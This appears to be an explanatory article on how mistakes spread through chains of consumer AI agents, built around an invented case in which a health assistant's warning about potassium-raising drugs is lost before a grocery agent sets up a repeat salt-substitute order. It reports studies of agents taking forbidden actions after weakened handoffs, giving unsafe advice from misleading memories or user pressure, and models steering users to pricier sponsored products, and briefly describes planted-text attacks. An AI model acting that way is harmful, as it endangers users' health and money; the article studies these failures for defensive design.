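# Error cascades in chains of consumer AI agents acting on each other's outputs

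## What a chain of consumer agents is

An AI agent is software that answers questions and also takes actions, such as placing an order, sending an email or adjusting a thermostat. It is built on a language model, a program that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. During 2026, several large companies began offering agents to households for health questions, groceries, payments and managing the home. One agent's output, such as dietary advice or a shopping list, can become another's input, so a mistake by one agent can spread to other products.

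Two or more agents form a chain when each acts on what the one before it produced. A handoff is the point where one agent's output becomes another's input. Agents earlier in the chain are upstream, and later ones are downstream. The agents do not have to exchange messages directly. A person who copies a meal plan from one app into another also makes a handoff, though it is slower and the person may notice an error.

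An error cascade is a mistake that later agents accept and build on, so that its effects spread or grow. The opposite is damping, where a later agent corrects or drops the mistake.

### The salt substitute

In an invented example, a user who has high blood pressure and takes a medicine that raises potassium lets a health assistant read the data from a home monitor. The assistant suggests replacing table salt with a potassium-based salt substitute "unless you take medicines that raise potassium". A meal planner follows the advice but leaves out the exception, writing only "use salt substitute" into the week's recipes. A grocery agent reads the recipes, finds a matching product and puts it on repeat order.

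The medical part of the example is real. Salt substitutes contain potassium chloride in place of sodium chloride, as PeaceHealth's *Potassium Chloride* explains, and grocery stores sell them without a prescription. ACE inhibitors, a common class of blood pressure drug, reduce the amount of potassium that the kidneys remove, and too much potassium in the blood (hyperkalaemia) can disturb the heart's rhythm. *Severe hyperkalaemia due to the concomitant use of salt substitutes* (Ray, Dorman and Watson, 1999) describes two patients on ACE inhibitors who developed the condition while using a salt substitute called Lo Salt. Their potassium returned to normal once they stopped using it. Two cases show that the interaction happens, but not how often. Even a clinician might not suspect a grocery item. The paper warns that, without vigilance, the salt substitute's role would have gone unnoticed and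 a doctor would have wrongly withdrawn the ACE inhibitor.

The exception, "unless you take medicines that raise potassium", applies to many of the people the advice is for. People with high blood pressure are the most likely to be told to cut down on salt, and they are also the people who take blood pressure drugs, some of which raise potassium.

No agent in this example needs to have stated a falsehood. The health assistant's sentence is correct and includes the exception. The planner's "Use salt substitute" is an instruction, so it is neither true nor false, and it would do no harm in most households. The grocery agent reports that it has set up a repeat order, and it has. An auditor who checked each agent's output for false statements would find nothing to correct. The planner's line may imply that the product suits this particular user, but that implication is false only because of the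 user's medicines, which the line doesn't mention. The exception was dropped at a handoff, and every agent after that did its job properly on an input that was no longer safe.

The effects also grew along the chain. The health assistant made one conditional suggestion, which the user could have ignored. The planner wrote it into several recipes, and from those recipes the grocery agent set up a recurring delivery that continues after everyone has forgotten why it started.

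### What does not count as a cascade

Agents make many mistakes that don't spread to other agents. If the grocery agent orders two kilograms of rice when the recipe calls for two hundred grams, the household has too much rice, but the error goes no further unless another agent bases a decision on the surplus.

Several agents can also fail in the same week without any cascade. The health assistant might misread one blood pressure value while the grocery agent, separately, picks the wrong brand of coffee. The test is whether correcting the upstream output alone would have prevented the other failure. If the health assistant had read the value correctly, the coffee would still be wrong, so those failures are independent. By contrast, if the words about medicines had reached the grocery agent in a form it could use, the salt substitute might never have gone on repeat order. Some cases fall between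 the two. Agents that run on similar models may get the same question wrong even though neither passed anything to the other.

An attack differs from a cascade in its origin. An attacker plants text in, for example, a web page or product description to steer an agent that reads it. The planted instruction may well travel the same route as an honest mistake, but the attacker can choose words that will survive each handoff, and the defender has an intruder to look for. The salt example has no attacker, so a filter for malicious instructions would correctly let every message through.

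In commercial steering, a model serves the interest of the company behind it, so the result is neither an accident nor a break-in. Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, an opinion piece from an advocacy group, cite a study by researchers at the University of Washington and Princeton in which most of the language models tested nudged users toward more expensive sponsored products, sometimes at double the price of an identical alternative. Such steering could still start a cascade if a downstream agent treated the paid recommendation as neutral advice and set up a standing order based on it.

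### The links on sale in late 2026

OpenAI opened a health section in ChatGPT to a small group of early users on 7 January 2026. People could connect medical records and wellness apps. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), the health information stayed in a separate space and never flowed back into ordinary chats. The company said the product was not for diagnosis or treatment. One of the apps available in the health section, from the grocery delivery company Instacart, turned meal plans into shopping lists, so health advice could feed into grocery shopping from the start.

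On 23 July OpenAI began rolling out a revised version of ChatGPT's health feature to adults in the United States, on free and paid plans. The new version no longer limits the use of health information to a dedicated space. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 70% of early users' health conversations took place outside that space, often in the middle of something else such as planning meals. With permission, ChatGPT can now draw on a person's medications or lab results in any conversation. It asks each time unless the user chooses to always allow access. That choice is a standing permission, which a person grants once and an agent can keep using for later tasks.

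In the salt example, this change can do both harm and good. Health information now reaches more conversations, but a meal planner with access to the medication list could also restore the missing exception, though only if the list is correct. OpenAI cautions that connected records may be incomplete or out of date, for example by still listing a drug the patient has stopped taking. With a salt substitute, the danger is a new prescription that has not yet reached the record.

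Health in ChatGPT mostly makes suggestions, but it can also act through other connected apps, for instance by sending a training plan to a running partner. For some sensitive actions, it may ask the user to confirm first. Its ability to act makes it an agent, since a program that only answered questions would not qualify. If the user has connected no such app, a person has to pass on the advice or act on it, by typing it into another product or going to the shop.

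Instacart's own assistant prepares a purchase for the user to complete. PYMNTS's *Instacart Reports Agentic AI Assistant Drives Bigger Grocery Orders* (2026) described its rollout to millions of American customers in June, and in September the company launched it across North America as Clementine. According to Engadget's *Instacart now has its own AI assistant called Clementine*, a user who asks for an easy dinner for two gets a recipe with a list of ingredients. The user doesn't have to copy these into a shopping list, but still taps to add them to the cart and pays. When asked to restock the pantry, Clementine works from earlier orders, so a product ordered by mistake could presumably return as a usual item. Grocery Dive lists automatic reordering among the assistant's functions, which would bring it closer to completing a purchase, but in Engadget's account the user still confirms the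 restocking list and pays for it. The unattended repeat order in the example is therefore at the limit of what Instacart offers, or slightly beyond it. Users can set food preferences such as nut-free, vegetarian or gluten-free, but these would not exclude a salt substitute.

Some consumer agents also make purchases. In September 2026, Meta released Muse, a personal agent that works across the apps a user connects. It can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list, and it checks with the user before buying anything (Meta, *Introducing Muse*, 2026). According to Stripe, the payments company that handles the checkout, the user approves the total of each transaction in the chat. On 13 November, OpenAI followed with a wallet for its "dots", agents that keep working in the background after the user closes the app. OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase and is initially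 limiting the service to American subscribers on the Pro plan (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). The buyer reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026).

Both products prepare the whole purchase and complete it once the user agrees. The user no longer has to retype a list or a card number to carry the output across, and only approves the purchase. In the salt example, the user would see a product and a price, while the words about medicines would have appeared several steps earlier. OpenAI expects even this approval to become less frequent. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that users should eventually be able to delegate purchases within limits on spending,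 category or time.

In the home, an agent's command usually takes effect directly. Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa have controlled lights and thermostats on request for years, and Muse can connect to smart-home, health and shopping apps, according to ChannelNews' *Meta's New Muse AI Agent Can Send Emails, Make Payments & Shop*. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse asks for approval of more sensitive actions but lets previously authorized, lower-risk tasks proceed. Meta gives sending an email and making a purchase as examples of sensitive actions, but it is unclear whether turning down the heating also counts. If it does not, home devices are where a chain of consumer agents can most easily turn advice into action without a person intervening.

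### Who joins the links

Sometimes one company builds the chain. Muse works next to a second agent, called Sentinel, and nothing that Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel approves it. Meta designed both sides of that handoff and can decide what information crosses it. (When Muse itself turns a recipe into a list and the list into a purchase, that is strictly one agent doing several jobs in a row, although a condition could get lost between the jobs in much the same way.)

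Two companies can also agree on a handoff. When a shopper picks a Walmart product inside Google's Gemini assistant, Walmart's agent Sparky takes over the basket, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports. Instacart has similar arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so a grocery conversation that starts in Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini can end in an Instacart order, according to Digital Commerce 360's *Instacart launches AI assistant Clementine, agentic commerce integrations* (2026). In these arrangements, each company knows its own half of the process well, and someone has at least considered how the two halves connect.

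This is not true of chains that form when a user connects products from several companies. A dot can link to more than 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*), and 4,000 apps make nearly eight million possible pairs. Many of those apps contain no agent, and most of the pairs would never interest anyone, but probably no company could have tried more than a small fraction of them. The salt example fits this kind of chain best, because the makers of the health assistant and the grocery agent may not know that their products are connected.

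Some retailers deliberately limit what outside agents can do in their stores. PYMNTS found that Amazon blocks outside agents while it builds its own, and that the fashion group Tapestry sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout, whereas the shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases. A shopper who plans with ChatGPT and buys on Amazon still has to carry the information from one to the other.

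### How many people use them

The advice end of the chain is already very large, but the buying end is small. OpenAI said in July 2026 that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, up from 230 million in January. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them, and that AI assistants account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. By PYMNTS's count, about 61 million Americans start their shopping research with AI, yet 59.7% of the most recent AI-assisted purchases were completed on Amazon's own website, where either the shopper or Amazon's software must have placed the order.

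Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to a New York Times report cited in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). It had processed $40 billion in total payments over the same days a year earlier, about two thousand times as much. OpenAI's Instant Checkout, an earlier feature for buying inside ChatGPT, attracted few users and closed in March 2026 (The Next Web, *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*).

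These figures don't count handoffs, so they don't show how many households have one agent acting on another's output. They do suggest that in most cases a person still stands between the advice and the purchase. That could change fairly quickly. On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to subscribers of its cheaper Plus plan worldwide (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). OpenAI describes dots as assistants that can take on "ongoing responsibilities".

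## How a suggestion becomes an instruction

The planner in the salt example dropped more than the warning about medicines. Suppose the health assistant's full message was: "Your readings are high. To cut down on sodium, consider trying a potassium-based salt substitute this week, unless you take medicines that raise potassium." The planner's version, "use salt substitute", also leaves out the reason, the timing, the type of substitute, and the fact that this was only a suggestion.

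### What the planner left out

| Part of the advice | Health assistant's message | Grocery agent's order |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "consider" | an item to buy |
| Condition | "unless you take medicines that raise potassium" | none |
| Scope | "this week" | every delivery until someone cancels |
| Source | software that saw a blood pressure monitor but no list of medicines | the recipes |
| Purpose | less sodium | cooking |

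The missing condition does the direct harm, but the other losses make the mistake harder to notice or undo. "Consider" leaves a decision to the user, and without it nobody has to make one. A one-week trial limits how much potassium the user takes in and gives everyone a chance to reconsider. Without the source, someone who finds the product in the cupboard months later may not know why it is there. The order has no provenance (a record of where a claim came from and on what conditions) beyond the recipes. If the product sold out, a grocery agent that knew its purpose could suggest herbs, but one that didn't would probably look for another brand of potassium chloride.

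Models seem to drop such qualifications more readily than facts. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, wrote 36 short workplace scenarios, each containing facts that the next agent needed and limits on their use, such as "not confirmed" or "Alex told me this privately". A language model summarised each scenario for the next agent, and another model scored how well the summary preserved the facts and limits, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully preserved). In ordinary summaries by three models, the limits scored between 0.88 and 0.95. When the researchers allowed only 25 words, the limits fell to between 0.56 and 0.69, while the facts stayed above 0.97. Between 25% and 39% of the limits vanished, but none of the facts did. The original conversations averaged only 29 words, so the models did not have to cut much.

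It is still unclear why models drop hedges and exceptions. Wang and colleagues tested whether models treat them as padding by labelling the same words as instructions instead of context. The scores changed by about 0.07 at most, in either direction. The study concerns privacy, so its percentages don't carry over to medical advice. But "for the coordinator only" and "unless you take medicines that raise potassium" both restrict the use of a fact that is otherwise correct.

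### From advice to command

Developers train language models to follow instructions and finish tasks. A model's input may mix orders, background and opinion, and the model has to work out which is which. Recipes, doctors and employers all use the imperative, so "Use salt substitute" looks the same whether it is optional or compulsory. A grocery agent's task is to buy what the recipes need, so it will probably treat the line as an order and leaving the item out as a failure. This explanation fits how developers build the models, though the experiments described here don't isolate training as the cause.

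Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied how models weaken a requirement when they pass it on. In their invented office tasks, one model correctly noted that an action had to wait, for instance because a document still needed a security review. A second model wrote the handoff, and a third chose what to do after seeing the handoff but not the full policy. When the handoff kept the requirement intact, the third model never chose the forbidden action. In one set of cases, the handoff left the unresolved approval for someone downstream to sort out. In that set, 76.7% of the handoffs no longer presented the requirement as binding, and the third model chose the forbidden action 60.8% of the time. Some handoffs still mentioned the missing approval, but as a formality.

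In another set of damaged handoffs, the acting model chose the forbidden action 81.2% of the time. Adding only a statement of what was missing lowered the rate to 73.4%, while adding only an explicit stop label lowered it to zero. The caveat "Unless you take medicines that raise potassium" states what to check but has no stop label, so it might have failed even if the planner had copied it word for word. "Do not order until the user has confirmed their medicines" would be more likely to work.

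Sun and colleagues told the acting model to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let caveats alone stop it from acting. The experiment therefore only shows what happens when the recipient takes the handoff literally, and consumer agents may be more careful. The damage to the handoffs themselves doesn't depend on that instruction.

### Factuality and faithfulness

A factuality error is an output that is false about the world, while a faithfulness error is an output that the agent's own input does not support. The two often occur together, but they need different checks.

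The auditor who found no false statements in the salt example was testing factuality. A test of faithfulness, which checks whether an agent's input supports its output, would reveal the planner's error. The planner's input recommended the salt substitute with an exception, and the planner had no information that the exception did not apply to this user, so the input did not support an unconditional "use salt substitute". The grocery agent was faithful in choosing the product, because the recipes asked for it. But the recipes covered only one week, so setting up a repeat order was unfaithful unless the household had asked for regular deliveries of such staples.

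Whether an output is faithful depends on which input it is compared with, and the input changes at every handoff. Someone who compares the order with the recipes will find that the recipes do call for a salt substitute. Only a comparison with the health assistant's message reveals the missing condition. A checker that compares neighbouring steps therefore has one chance to catch the mistake, at the handoff where it happens, because the mistake is then part of the source for later steps.

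An output can also be false even when it is faithful to its source. If the planner relied on an out-of-date medical record, "no medicines that raise potassium" would be faithful to the record but wrong about the user. Fixing the error would require updating the record, because even a careful summary would repeat it.

### Confidence laundering

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that a handoff between agents hides how uncertain a decision was. An agent may find several options plausible before it commits to one, but the next agent receives only the option it chose. In their illustration, an agent choosing among three search queries gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 in one case, and 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 in another. It sends the same query both times, so the next agent cannot tell from the query alone that the second choice was nearly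 even. The next agent can look for other signs of trouble, such as poor search results, but these give it a new estimate of the uncertainty and don't recover the original one. Shi and colleagues use "confidence laundering" to describe how a shaky decision arrives as a tidy query, form or answer, which the next agent then trusts too much.

The logic holds for any handoff that passes on only the chosen output. In the salt example, a planner could write "use salt substitute" whether or not it had checked the user's medicines.

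The experiment supports a narrower claim, that an answer by itself carries little trace of the doubt behind it. A small model, Qwen-1.5B, used web search to answer each question 20 times, and the researchers counted it as uncertain when its answers varied widely in meaning. They then measured how well a separate predictor could detect that uncertainty from what the model handed off, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The final answer alone gave 0.62. Adding a confidence score gave 0.67, a written description of the doubt 0.79, and data from inside the model 0.87. The claim that later agents become overconfident because this doubt is lost rests mostly on argument. The paper includes a chart in which several models are less overconfident when they receive a signal of uncertainty, but it does not explain how the researchers measured overconfidence.

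Shi and colleagues favour passing on the internal data. That requires access to the model and a recipient that can use the data, which is unlikely when a user connects products from different companies. A plain written description would still help considerably, since it achieved nearly two thirds of the improvement. A confidence score alone would do little in the salt example, because the health assistant could be entirely confident in its advice, including the exception. The grocery agent would still lack the exception, and could not work out from "95% confident" which households to leave out.

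### Rewriting the rewrite

Several experiments have passed a text through a long series of models. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran 1,800 chains of 50 steps each, using six models and 20 starting texts. Each chain repeated one task, which was to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. Texts drifted towards typical values of tone, difficulty and length, and they drifted most when the instructions left the most freedom. Toxic language almost disappeared within a few steps. The first rewrite was often a poor guide to later ones. In one comparison, Mistral-7B began with less toxic text than Llama3-8B but had more toxic text after nine steps. The study did not track conditions or exceptions. Still, turning health advice into recipes is a loose task, closer to taking inspiration than to rephrasing, so it leaves more room for drift.

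*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) examined how content changes when models translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. In one news item, a court fined a lorry driver after a load of slabs fell on a passing car. After ten rounds of translation through Thai, the story was about a bus fined over a large rock, and by the hundredth round a small car was receiving compensation. The researchers call their main score factuality, but it compares each version with the original text, so it measures faithfulness as the term is used above. Translation through French did little damage. In the hardest setting, with two models and four other languages, only about 5% of the statements still agreed with the original after ten rounds.

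Some settings limited the damage. When the researchers set the randomness of the model's output almost to zero, the score dipped in the first two rounds and then held steady. Stricter instructions to preserve the meaning also helped. The experiment used small models from 2023 and 2024 and ran text through 100 translations, so the results are weak evidence about a chain of three current agents.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested newer models and separated the possible causes. It used 56 small text games, each with hidden rules that could be explained in 300 characters. In one setup, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In the other, eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. By the end, the chain had learned about as much as the single agent had after four rounds.

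A new agent with the complete record did as well as the old one, so changing agents did not cause the loss. Shortening the record once lowered performance, and summarising earlier summaries lowered it further. When each writer could consult the full record as well as the last note, equally short notes recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was largest. Telling the writers to record their evidence or keep a structured ledger changed little. Liu's agents had to discover the rules, whereas the health assistant stated its exception outright, so the size of the loss may not transfer. The remedy probably does, because an agent that reads the original advice as well as the recipes can still copy the exception into the shopping list.

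In three-step chains, Wang and colleagues found only a modest loss of limits when each agent received the whole previous message. When agents recalled only part of it, the survival score fell by 0.38 for GPT-5-mini and 0.28 for a DeepSeek model.

### Memory as a handoff to the same agent

Agents with long-term memory often recall only part of what they saved, because they retrieve only the notes that seem relevant. Such an agent is handing information to itself, perhaps months later, and a hedge or condition can get lost just as it can between two agents. The note may also be out of date if the user's circumstances have changed.

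*MemEvoBench*, a set of tests by Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), includes a risk called medication decision carryover, in which an agent reuses an old change of medicine as a rule without checking the present situation. In the sample case, a user wants to copy an uncle who takes weekend breaks from lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor. The unsafe answer suggests skipping doses on the most relaxed days. In another case, closer to the salt example, ibuprofen has always worked for a user's migraines, but the user has since started warfarin, a blood thinner that makes ibuprofen risky. The unsafe answer still recommends ibuprofen, taken with food.

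The researchers wrote 108 questions on health, food safety, finance and four other fields, and gave the models a mixture of sound and misleading memories. Most of the misleading ones were largely accurate but omitted a caveat or generalised too far. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 27.3% of the first-round questions without memories and 67.0% with them. The figures for Qwen3-32B were 50.5% and 85.2%. But on separate tasks that required tools, Qwen3-32B failed about as often without memories (78.3%) as with them (77.1%), so the memories can't explain those failures.

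These rates show that models often fail to notice when a memory is misleading. Because Xie and colleagues planted the misleading memories, the rates don't show how often an agent's memory goes wrong in ordinary use. Users can make the problem worse. When simulated users praised risky shortcuts and complained about caution, GPT-5's rate of unsafe answers in the third round rose from 59% to 78%. Giving agents web search and a tool to correct their memories helped considerably, cutting Gemini's first-round rate from 67% to 19%.

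### Messages with fields for conditions

Agents can pass on structured messages instead of free text. The health assistant, for example, could send separate fields for the product, the condition, an expiry date, the source and the purpose. The planner could then rewrite the recipes freely without changing those fields.

There is good evidence that explicit limits on sharing information can reduce leaks. Wang and colleagues attached to each fact a list of the people allowed to see it. Two models then leaked private information in none of 48 tests, and a third leaked it in four. Clear prose also helped. With GPT-5-mini, the vague instruction "use discretion" still led to 35 leaks in 48 tests, but calling the information confidential cut them to two.

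The researchers had filled in the lists correctly themselves. When they made 30% of the labels wrong, the two main models leaked in 11 and 15 of the 48 tests. When they reversed the lists, the models leaked in 44 and 38. Models that filled in a structured form themselves did not reliably preserve more than models that wrote free text. GPT-5-mini scored slightly lower with the form than with free text (0.94 against 0.98), and DeepSeek scored slightly higher (0.83 against 0.78). A field for conditions would have helped in the salt example only if the health assistant had filled it in properly and the planner had passed it on.

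The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent are open standards for connecting agents to tools and to one another. The 2025 versions of both let developers attach extra data to a message, such as a condition or a source, but an agent that doesn't recognise an entry can generally ignore it. *Building Trustworthy Graph-Agentic RAG for Social Good* (Bommireddy and Bommireddy, 2026) proposes a stricter design for systems that handle matters such as public benefits. Each piece of evidence would include its issuer and the period for which it is valid, and later stages could reject a message with parts missing. The paper reports no experiment showing how well the design works or how many useful messages it would block.

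Requiring the receiving agent to check before it acts can make a large difference, even when the message is poor. When Sun and colleagues told the acting model to check for authorisation before doing anything, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, although the damaged handoffs were unchanged. A grocery agent with a similar rule might ask about medicines before ordering any potassium-based product, regardless of what was in the recipes. The recipes would still lack the exception, so another agent that read them would need its own rule.

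## How errors add up along a chain and around a loop

The planner's lost exception is one mistake at one handoff, and a chain with several handoffs has several chances to go wrong. The product rule gives a first estimate of the risk. If each of four steps is right 95% of the time, all four are right 0.95⁴ ≈ 81.5% of the time. In general, if each of n steps is right with probability p, the whole chain is right with probability pⁿ.

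*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the rule to calculate how many steps a system can take before it has probably made a mistake. The result is 14 steps at 95% accuracy per step and 69 at 99%. Cutting each agent's error rate from 5% to 1% therefore allows a chain about five times as long for the same overall risk.

### What the product rule leaves out

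The product rule holds if the agents' mistakes are independent, no agent corrects another's mistake, and any mistake spoils the result. Consumer chains probably meet none of these conditions.

In a short chain, the product rule can be a good guide to the worst case even if the agents' errors are not independent. Suppose each of the four agents is wrong on 5% of households. The rule predicts that the chain is right 81.5% of the time. If the agents' mistakes never coincide, which is the worst case, it is right 80% of the time. If all four go wrong on the same households, for instance those with unusual prescriptions, it is right 95% of the time. Mistakes that cluster on the same households therefore mostly make the rule too pessimistic.

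That argument assumes each agent's 95% stays fixed, but an agent may do worse after an earlier mistake. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later on. This effect was no smaller in larger models, but models that reason at length before answering mostly avoided it. Each model was reading its own past errors, so the result may not apply to an agent that reads another's output.

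*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls the product rule "only a baseline" and cites a similar pattern in an older coding agent. The agent's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Hard tasks may explain part of that gap, since they cause both the first failure and the next one.

The rule also counts harmless mistakes. If only one mistake in five could hurt anyone, each step has a 1% chance of a harmful one, and four steps avoid them 96.1% of the time. In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun applied similar reasoning to a single model's output. He argued that if each token (a word or part of a word) has an error probability e, a text of n tokens has a (1 − e)ⁿ chance of being correct, which shrinks as the text gets longer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that errors don't compound so uniformly.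 If they did, asking a model the same question several times would produce several failures, but in practice the most common answer is often more accurate than a single one.

### Adding correction

Let e(k) be the chance that the chain's output is wrong after k steps. At the next step, an agent that receives a wrong input fixes it with probability c, the correction rate. An agent that receives a right input spoils it with probability q, the new-error rate. The chance of error after that step is

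e(k+1) = e(k)(1 − c) + (1 − e(k))q

The first part is the old mistakes that survive, and the second is the new ones. The table starts from a correct input and sets q at 5%.

| Correction rate c | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 4 steps | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 9.8% | 18.5% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 5.0% | 9.3% | 15.9% | 33.3% |
| 0.3 | 5.0% | 8.3% | 11.7% | 14.3% |
| 0.6 | 5.0% | 6.8% | 7.6% | 7.7% |

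With no correction, the formula gives the same answer as the product rule. A correction rate of 0.3 lowers the error after four steps from 18.5% to 11.7%. The difference is much larger in a long chain. After 40 steps, a chain without correction is wrong 87% of the time, while one with c = 0.3 has levelled off at q/(q + c), or 14.3%, where each step fixes as many mistakes as it adds.

Even with correction, the error in the table rises at every step. At the second step, with c = 0.3, correction removes 1.5 percentage points of error and new mistakes add 4.75. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) gives the same condition for a team of models revising its answer, which improves only if the revision repairs more errors than it introduces. An agent added to check the others, if it fixes 30% of the wrong lines and spoils 5% of the right ones, therefore increases the error whenever fewer than one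 line in seven was wrong to begin with.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, tested an equivalent formula on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B. They asked each model to answer the same question again over five rounds, estimated the two rates from a single round, and found that the predicted curve closely followed the measured one. When they changed the initial accuracy, the final accuracy still settled at the same level. But the rates are more likely to stay constant when one model repeats one task than in a consumer chain, where each agent does a different job and sees different information.

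A mistake that gets past one agent may also be the kind that gets past the next. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) multiplied the rates at which false claims got past each handoff in a four-agent pipeline and predicted that 10.6% would survive, but measured 16.2%.

The correction rate also depends on the mistake. A grocery agent can notice that two kilograms of rice is too much for one dinner because it has the recipe. Nothing in the recipes shows that the exception is missing, so c for that mistake is close to zero unless the agent asks about medicines or looks up the original advice.

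### The chance of a mistake and the size of its harm

The formula gives the chance that the final output is wrong, whether that output leads to one unsuitable packet or a year of deliveries. Suppose the chain orders the wrong product 11.7% of the time. A single purchase then results in an average of 0.117 wrong packets per household, and a monthly repeat order that nobody cancels results in 1.4 over a year. A company that halved the error rate but made the order monthly would still send out six times as many wrong packets in a year.

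Harm doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to the number of packets. An unopened packet does no harm, and the danger from potassium depends on how much the person eats, which medicine they take and how well their kidneys work. The repeat order matters mainly because without it, the mistake would end when the packet ran out, unless somebody decided to buy another.

Some effects also can't be corrected. Wang, Wen and colleagues add a third state, irreversible failure, to the usual "right" and "wrong". In their example, which uses invented numbers, a run without errors has a 3% chance of picking one up at each step, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. With no recovery, about 10% of runs avoid permanent failure for 100 steps. If agents have a 25% chance per step of recovering from an error, about 60% do. The example shows why early correction is better than late correction.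 The paper also points out that restoring an agent to an earlier state doesn't undo what it has already done in the outside world. Correcting a recipe, for example, doesn't recall a delivery or lower anyone's potassium.

### How a mistake spreads through a network

Outside a simple chain, an agent can read several others, and agents can read each other's outputs repeatedly. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, built a model for such networks that follows one false claim. An agent adopts the claim when it repeats it or relies on it. The model has three ingredients:

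- β (beta) is the chance that an agent adopts the claim in a given round from one upstream agent that holds it.
- δ (delta) is the chance that an agent that holds the claim drops it in a given round.
- A, the connection matrix, is a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another's output and a 0 elsewhere.

δ resembles the correction rate c, except that c covers a mistake an agent has just received, and an agent that rejects the claim on arrival lowers β instead. Nothing in the model corresponds to q, because it follows a single claim and ignores new ones.

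Let sⱼ be the chance that upstream agent j holds the claim. The chance that it passes the claim on is βsⱼ, so the chance that it fails to is 1 − βsⱼ. If an agent reads several others, and each has an independent chance, the claim stays out only if all of them fail. The chance of that is the product of the separate failures, and one minus the product is the chance that at least one succeeds. Adding the agent's own chance of keeping a claim it already holds gives the full rule, where aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads agent j:

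sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))[1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βaᵢⱼsⱼ(t))]

Early on, all these chances are small, so the product is close to a simple sum. If an agent reads two others that each hold the claim with a chance of 10%, and β is 0.5, the exact chance of adoption is 9.75%, while the sum gives 10%. With sums in place of products, every round multiplies the list of chances by the same matrix, (1 − δ)I + βA, where I is the identity matrix. In the long run, the chances change by a factor of 1 − δ + βρ(A) per round, where ρ(A) is the spectral radius of A, so they grow when βρ(A) is greater than δ.

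The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among a matrix's eigenvalues. It can be pictured as a game in which every agent starts with one marble. In each round, every agent sends a copy of each marble it holds to every agent that reads its output, then discards the originals. The spectral radius is the factor by which the total number of marbles eventually changes per round. If five agents all read one another, each marble becomes four, so the spectral radius is 4. In a one-way ring, each marble moves to the next agent and the total never changes, so the spectral radius is 1. In a one-way chain of five agents, the marbles move along and drop off the end until none are left after five rounds, so the spectral radius is 0.

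The growth condition comes from epidemiology. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) gives the standard version, in which an infection dies out if its transmission rate divided by its recovery rate is below one over the spectral radius. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) uses a similar threshold for agents.

### Why a chain can fail without meeting the condition

A one-way chain can never meet the growth condition, because β times zero is zero, but it can still carry a mistake from one end to the other. Xie, Zhu and colleagues' data include such a case. The paper's appendix describes the layout they call "layered" as a one-way chain of five agents in which each reads only the one before.

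The researchers planted a meaningless codeword at one agent, ran 20 trials of five rounds for each layout, and counted an agent as having adopted the codeword if it appeared in the agent's output. They then chose the β and δ that best fit the results. The spectral radii below follow from the links listed in the appendix. In the layout with backward links, the researchers added each possible link with a 30% chance, so the exact spectral radius depends on which links were added.

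| Layout of five agents | Spectral radius | β × spectral radius | δ | Share of agents with the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub with four workers | 2 | 1.34 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 4 | 1.48 | 0.025 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some backward links | 0 to 1.7 | 0 to 1.5 | 0.020 | 82% |

The one-way chain doesn't meet the condition, yet 92% of its agents ended up with the codeword. The codeword spread less in the chain with backward links, which should be at least as dangerous under the condition. The product rule is a better guide for a one-way chain. If β is 0.92, a claim that gets one chance at each of four handoffs reaches the last agent 72% of the time, and more often if the agents have several rounds.

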